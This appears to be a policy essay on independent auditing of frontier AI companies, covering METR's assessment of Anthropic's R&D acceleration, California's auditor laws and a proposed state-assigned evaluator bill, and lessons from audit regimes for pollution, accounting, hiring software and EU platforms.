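METR then examined the speed-up itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of work for one person. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

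METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, a combined index of test scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

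METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

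The assessment let outsiders compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

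The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the data, but a doubling in the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after publication, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold, but its stated reasons suggest that METR's review may have had little to do with the decision.

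Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This concern is legitimate, since details of how to speed up AI research would help a careless competitor. But it also means that redactions are likely to be heaviest on AI research acceleration, where the public most needs to see the evidence.

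METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so. But the table doesn't let other experts check METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn some of what they need from records, but often need an employee to tell them which records to request. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about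 safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to discipline someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with a trusted partner, but an employee who knows that a colleague lost their job after talking to METR may decide not to tell an assessor about a rushed test. Whistleblower law may protect a formal report of serious danger, but much of what assessors want to hear is informal and may not seem important to the person who mentions it.

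OpenAI's new programme does little to solve this problem. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved.

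Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule is defensible because one employee's recollection may be wrong or incomplete. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which puts some pressure on the company. But this helps only with information that reaches Apollo, and an employee who has to go through OpenAI first may decide to say nothing.

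### How these assessments differ from audits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, test or supplement a company's own work. METR's review of the February risk report was mainly meant to confirm Anthropic's work, by checking whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion. METR also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring to see whether that safeguard would hold up. A developer might bring in SecureBio to supplement its staff's knowledge of biology.

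In most current outside work, a company can hire a specialist for one question without opening all its records, and the specialist can often start quickly. But the work starts from the company's own assessment, and the company usually decides which part of that assessment the outsider will see.

The kind of auditor Brundage and colleagues propose would judge the company against outside standards as well as its own policy, and could widen the audit's scope if the evidence pointed elsewhere. Apollo Research's proposals move in this direction. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases assessments on trying to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

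METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to an audit than the earlier visits did, and the work approached the second of the four assurance levels in length. But METR assessed only whether Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold for automated research, not whether the company had set that threshold in the right place.

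## Who should choose, pay and oversee the auditors?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outsiders who assessed them in 2026 and decided how much those outsiders could see. In an ordinary commercial audit, the company also pays the auditor. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are turning to AI evaluators while still learning about the evaluators' conflicts of interest. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

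The conflict of interest is stronger in frontier AI than in most fields because there are so few developers. An auditor that upsets one may lose a large share of its income.

### When hiding a finding pays

Suppose an auditor learns that a developer's engineers routinely skip a safety check before deadlines. An auditor that cared only about money would leave this out of its report whenever

*q* × *F* > *p* × *D*

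*F* is the future fees the auditor expects from this client, and *q* is the increase in the chance of losing the client if the auditor reports the finding. On the other side, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes the omission, and *D* is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost business.

If an auditor earns $2 million a year from the developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, *F* is $10 million. If reporting raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the expected loss is $4 million. If keeping quiet carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $20 million, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so the auditor is $3 million better off keeping quiet. These numbers are invented, but they show which term each reform has to change.

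| Reform | Term it changes | Expected fees lost by reporting | Expected penalty for hiding | Auditor gains by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $4 million | $1 million | Hiding |
| An outside body assigns and pays the auditor | *q* falls from 40% to 5% | $0.5 million | $1 million | Reporting |
| The auditor cannot be rehired after one more year | *F* falls to $2 million | $0.8 million | $1 million | Reporting |
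| A supervisor inspects a sample of audits | *p* rises from 5% to 15% | $4 million | $3 million | Hiding |
| Inspections and a larger penalty | *p* rises to 15%, *D* to $30 million | $4 million | $4.5 million | Reporting |
| A ban on payment by result | None of the four | $4 million | $1 million | Hiding |

The ban on payment by result, in the last row, stops a client from offering a bonus for a clean report, which would give the auditor even more reason to hide problems. But it doesn't remove the original reason, which is that the client can hire a different auditor next year.

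Raising the penalty has a limit too, since an auditor worth $15 million can't lose $30 million. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it approved the energy company Enron's books, to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving the books. One possible reason is that the partners who look after a big client gain a lot from keeping it, while the rest of the firm shares the loss if things go wrong.

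Working for free doesn't remove the problem either. METR and Transluce took no fee for some of their work in 2026, but they needed access to AI models and records that only the companies could give them. In the model, *F* should therefore include anything valuable that the company controls.

The model also assumes that hiding a finding is a deliberate choice. Perhaps more often, an auditor gives a client the benefit of the doubt on many close questions, or doesn't look very hard. A supervisor will struggle to prove that any one of those judgements was dishonest, so the threat of punishment does little to deter auditors. Reducing the auditor's dependence on the client works better, because it gives the auditor less reason to be generous. AI audits involve many close questions, which is the best argument for changing who appoints the auditor instead of relying on punishment.

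### Six ways to appoint and supervise an auditor

The table gives a simple version of each design. Governments could combine several of them. For example, a supervisory board could inspect auditors that a separate fund assigns.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who accredits | Who sanctions | Who sees the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor | The developer | The developer | Nobody, or a professional body | Courts and customers | The developer, and anyone it chooses |
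| Pooled fees, assigned auditor | An independent body | All developers, through a levy | The independent body | The independent body, which can stop assigning work | The independent body and the developer |
| Supervisory board | The developer | The developer | The board | The board, with fines and bans | The developer; the board can inspect the auditor's files |
| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government | The government, by withdrawing a licence | The private regulator; the government can demand it |
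| Government testing institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government | Ministers and the legislature | The government and the developer |
| Audit required by an insurer | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | The developer, directly or through its premium | The insurer | The insurer, which can stop accepting the auditor's work | The insurer and the developer |

The easiest arrangement is for the developer to hire the auditor. This requires no new agency, and the developer can pick a specialist who understands its systems. The public's main protection is the auditor's concern for its reputation, which works only if outsiders eventually learn when an audit was bad.

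With pooled fees, every developer pays into a fund, and an independent body assigns an auditor to each company and pays it from the fund. The developer can complain about a harsh auditor but can't fire it. Researchers tested a version of this with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The design's weakness is that it depends on how well the independent body chooses auditors. If its staff can't tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, they may assign a company an independent auditor who does poor work.

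Under a supervisory board, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. The usual template is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. In the model, such a board raises *p* and *D* but does not change *q* or *F*. How much it raises *p* depends on how thoroughly it inspects. A board that checks one audit in five, and spots a hidden finding in half of those it checks, adds only about ten percentage points to *p*.

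Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more radical arrangement called *regulatory markets*. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a particular harm, and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check that the developer follows them. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper and less intrusive ways to achieve the same outcomes. They could also pay engineers more than a government agency can, and revise their rules faster.

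But a private regulator can also win clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch this by measuring outcomes and withdrawing licences. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud, where a lax regulator's clients would soon have higher rates of harm than other companies. With catastrophic risks, the clients of both lax and strict regulators may go years without a disaster. The government would have to judge regulators by near misses and the quality of their methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped they would provide.

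Government institutes such as the UK's AISI do not depend on fees from developers, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that few private auditors have. But where testing is voluntary, a developer can withhold access from an institute it dislikes. A public body can also make the same mistakes as a company, as AISI did when it left models on the open internet.

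An insurer has the opposite incentive to a developer, since it loses money if an audit misses something. An auditor that the insurer selects would therefore lose business by being too generous. This arrangement is very attractive for ordinary harms, but the insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers also have little claims history from which to price such a disaster, and a rich developer may go without a policy unless the law or its customers require one.

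In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more diverse expertise and methods. Both are useful tests for these designs. Company-hired auditors do poorly on conflicts of interest. A single government institute does well on that but offers less diversity, because everyone depends on one team's ideas about what to test. Pooled fees could meet both tests if there were enough competent auditors to assign.

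CDT also warns that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts agree on little about the key risks. None of the six designs solves these problems, and even an auditor with no conflict of interest can run a bad test. But the designs differ in who settles the disagreements about risk. Under an insurance scheme, for example, auditors would concentrate on the harms the policy covers.

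For catastrophic risk, the most promising combination is assigned auditors and a supervisor that inspects their work. Somebody with legal authority would have to set this up. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote audits of this kind. AVERI can help develop standards, but it can't force a developer to accept an auditor, and it can't ban an auditor that misbehaves.

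### What California enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. Senate Bill 813 creates a state designation for auditors with proven expertise. Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who sells certain kinds of AI audit to register with the state. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, unlike the law Illinois passed in July.

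Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to California's Government Operations Agency to become an *independent verification organisation*. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and are free from the control of the company they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

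The assessed company may pay the organisation at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result (see the last row of the first table). The company can still choose a different organisation for its next assessment.

Verification under SB 813 is explicitly voluntary. No company has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in the state. A company that does so gets little legal protection. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could show the court its audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the plaintiff could argue that the audit was superficial.

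The first version of the bill was much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year periods. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

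The California Senate Judiciary Committee described this as an "immunity shield" and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree on liability bills, both opposed it. "Immunity" is somewhat too strong, because a plaintiff could have rebutted the presumption. But the committee was right to worry about incentives. Developers will pay more for a certificate that is worth more in court, so a certifier stands to lose more by refusing to grant one.

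Legislators removed the presumption and later dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety. The commission was still in the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in June 2026, which also defined audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies will therefore help to shape the standards for their own auditors. This is probably unavoidable because they employ so many of the experts, but it makes the safety experts' role in those groups important.

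A verification organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. The law does not require the report to include what the organisation found at each developer, so the state could read it without learning whether those developers are safe.

### The register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to more auditors than SB 813, but not until later. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only a registered auditor may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit*, one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This definition would probably exclude a general test of whether a model can write attack code but include a check on whether a developer follows its published safety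 framework, because California law requires large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks.

To register, an auditor must pay a fee and supply information, including its standard procedure and the basis for any claims it makes about its accuracy. The law does not require an entrance exam, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. Anyone can report misconduct through the register's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do.

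The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It may not assess a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
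- Individuals may not join an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from these rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The exemption makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. These firms have long experience with independence rules but less experience testing whether a language model is hiding an ability.

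The audit report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how the company could fix it. It must also state what the auditor could not assess and where it lacked access. These are good requirements, but the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years, which would help investigators after an incident.

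Together, the two laws modestly increase the chance that misconduct is detected and the penalty for it. An auditor can now lose its registration, and a colleague who objects to misconduct has somewhere to report it. But the laws do almost nothing about the fees an auditor loses by reporting bad news, because the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it expected a separate Californian regime to fragment standards that national and international bodies were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits that companies have already done for similar requirements elsewhere. Standards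 may still fragment, since Virginia is studying its own licensing system. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

### State-assigned evaluators under the ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would change who appoints the auditor. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from her office, describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" who would oversee large frontier developers, meaning those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The bill is not yet law, and legislators may change it as much as they changed SB 813.

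Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also bring more companies under the state's AI rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, puts the new threshold at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in several current state laws. He strongly endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems, and says it implements the recommendations of a recent report from the Newsom administration. The bill came less than three months after Newsom asked a group of experts, in September, to advise on whether to require embedded evaluators at all.

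State assignment would greatly reduce *q*, because a developer could not replace an evaluator it disliked. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would also let the California Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A state-assigned evaluator's warning could therefore reach an agency with the power to stop the work.

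Having the state assign evaluators also has risks. An evaluator who spends a year in a developer's office may come to see things as its staff do, even with no fee at stake, so the state would need to rotate evaluators. Employees may also be more guarded with someone the state has sent than with someone their employer invited. Congress might also override the state's law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposals.

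### Practical objections

The most serious practical objection is that too few people can do the work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". METR supplies evaluators to both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only three or four organisations can audit a frontier developer, an independent body has little choice about whom to assign, and a supervisor will hesitate to ban one of them even for serious misconduct.

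A legal duty to have audits could plausibly create steady demand and lead people to train for the work, but that would take years, and a sudden duty would attract unqualified firms first. States could begin with the few largest developers, which pose the greatest risks and which a small number of teams could audit. Accountants and security specialists could take over the parts of an audit that don't require AI expertise, such as checking approval dates and access records. The state would also need money and staff. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an early version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year, and a register is much simpler to run than a system of inspections.

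As the number of auditors grows, developers can shop around for a lenient one. If five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a developer with doubtful controls, a developer that tries all five has an 83% chance of getting at least one approval. AB 1405 doesn't prevent this, because a company can keep an unfavourable report private and commission another. Assigning auditors to developers would stop it. A simpler remedy is to make developers disclose every auditor they have engaged, and let a departing auditor explain publicly why it left.

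Auditors may also work through a checklist and miss whatever isn't on it. Those who fear punishment have more reason to do this, because a completed checklist is a good defence if something later goes wrong. Stricter supervision can therefore make auditors more honest but less curious. SB 813 leaves some room for judgement, because applicants propose their own methods and the agency must regularly review its criteria. A supervisor could also reward curiosity by planting faults in a practice system and seeing which auditors find them.

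When staff move between auditors and developers, the conflict of interest in the model also affects individuals. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it, even if her employer has none. Such moves are common in a field this small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and an auditor who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems.

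AB 1405 keeps a company's recent employees from auditing their own former work, but it lets an evaluator apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed that rule. A waiting period does make auditing less attractive to the people it needs, because developers pay so well. Applying it only to those who lead an audit or sign the report would keep most of the benefit and deter far fewer people.

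Developers also fear that auditors will leak their secrets. Secure rooms and company-owned equipment reduce this risk under any of the designs, but it also depends on how auditors are appointed. Under a pooled system, one team might see the training methods of several rivals in the same year. The body that assigns auditors could keep separate teams for competing developers, though this would require even more auditors. SB 813 makes lapses in cybersecurity a ground for losing the state's designation. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred the disclosure of confidential information, but the enacted version leaves this to contracts and professional codes. A developer can write a contract broad enough to keep embarrassing findings secret as well as its technology, so a law that requires audits should also specify which findings no contract can suppress.

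## Have mandatory audits worked in other fields?

Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund is the only reform from the previous section that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. The evidence on audits of company accounts, hiring software and online platforms is less rigorous, but the rules in those fields are closer to the ones lawmakers are now writing for AI.

| Field | Who chooses the auditor | Standard | Can someone repeat the measurement? | Who can act on a bad result |
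|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution in Gujarat, after reform | Researchers, at random | Legal limit for each pollutant | Yes, within days | State regulator |
| US company accounts | The company's board | Detailed and long established | Largely, from the same records | Audit regulator, securities regulator, investors |
| Hiring software in New York City | The employer | A set formula, but no pass mark | Rarely, because outsiders lack the data | City agency, mostly after complaints |
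| Large online platforms in the EU | The platform | Broad legal duties, few benchmarks | For some duties | European Commission |
| Frontier AI | Usually the developer | Unsettled | For some controls, but not for the chance of a catastrophe | Depends on the law |

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the work would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

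In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules and left the others under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

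Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat visits found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so it is unlikely that the reform worked only by attracting better auditors.

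The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up. This result is less certain than the one on honesty because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped such readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

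The trial also can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the bonuses separately.

Gujarat's old audit system had safeguards much like those in California's new register of AI auditors, but they did little good while clients chose and paid their own auditors. This is the best available evidence for changing who appoints AI auditors, although it comes from one industry in one state.

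The repeat visits would be harder to copy for AI. A second team could check within days whether a developer's test environments block outside traffic, or rerun a sample of its safety tests. But no instrument measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so a second team couldn't check that by measuring it again. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the trial, far more than could audit a frontier developer today. Its regulator was also willing to act on bad results, and in the year before the trial about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity as a penalty.

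### Company accounts after Enron

The US energy company Enron hid debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships it controlled, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and slightly more from selling it other services. Andersen's staff destroyed documents about the audit, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

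Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors, barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies still pay their auditors and can keep the same firm for decades. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any field, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

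The PCAOB's inspections produce a published record of how often auditors do poor work, which AI auditing lacks. An audit counts as deficient if inspectors find that the audit firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The table combines figures from the PCAOB, Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025) and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

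| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, Big Four firms | Deficient audits, all inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | – |

Two decades after the reform, about a quarter of the inspected audits by the four largest firms still lacked enough evidence. These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors focus on selected audits and areas of risk. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts.

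CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether the fall to 8% reflects better audits. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and the odds that chance explains the drop from 2024 are about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the PCAOB did not publish a study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before. The article calls its suspicion of political pressure speculative. The firms may have improved, but the public can't tell because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. A supervisor for AI auditors would be vulnerable in the same way if the government could replace its board.

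Financial auditors have a large advantage over AI auditors because they and their inspectors mostly agree on what correct accounts look like. They also get feedback, because companies correct their accounts or go bankrupt often enough for investigators to compare the auditor's opinion with what happened.

Catastrophes from AI would be too rare for auditors to be judged by their record, since an excellent auditor and a useless one could easily have the same one. Suppose that auditors examined five frontier developers every year for ten years, approved all of them, and no catastrophe followed. Those 50 results would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a catastrophe risk of almost 6% per developer per year.

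### Bias audits in New York City

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. For example, if it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. US officials have traditionally suspected discrimination when the ratio falls below that level. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

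About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and the required notices to job applicants for 13 (about 3%).

Nobody knows how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules the other factors. Employers judge this for themselves, so one may need an audit for a product that another can use without one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

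Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. The fine for not publishing can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit that suggests discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

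Even the published audits are hard to compare. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their software, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the vendor's system or its training data.

The city did little to make up for these gaps. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the responsible agency handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The agency had found one possible breach at 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to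 Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Langley, Timko and Schmidt all write for firms in the bias-audit business, which gains from stricter enforcement, but the criticism comes from the Comptroller.

A regulator would notice a missing audit more easily in frontier AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and everyone knows who they are. But a law could still let a developer decide which internal models or test environments the audit covers, and outsiders would then face the same uncertainty about those. New York's experience also suggests that a duty to publish works poorly if publishing a bad result would hurt a company more than publishing nothing.

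### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Under the main independence rules listed in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), an auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, serve it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

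Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consulting firm FTI audited X, and the specialist company Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

The auditors found fault with most of their clients. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services received an adverse or qualified overall opinion in the first round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports negative overall opinions for 19 of 23 services in the second. The audits also give a separate opinion on each legal duty, and the negative share of these opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the rounds. KPMG presents this as steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors, and a more lenient reading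 of the law would produce the same figures. A service's results can also change abruptly. Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative opinions to having the highest share of them, although it kept the same auditor.

Auditors were most critical where they could check something specific. In the second round, 43% of the audit reports contained a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly told users what they had decided about reported content and how to appeal. Zornetta finds that the first auditors found significant errors in nearly all the platforms' transparency reports, even though most of these auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and did little independent testing.

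They were much gentler on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. This duty has no agreed benchmarks, and Albert shows that most auditors gave a favourable opinion if the platform had a documented procedure. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) likewise criticises the auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law. For four platforms that the European Commission was already investigating, the auditors declined to give an opinion on systemic risk. The accounting firms' industry group had advised this, on the grounds that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. That is a reason for caution, but the public then gets no independent opinion in the cases where there is most reason for concern.

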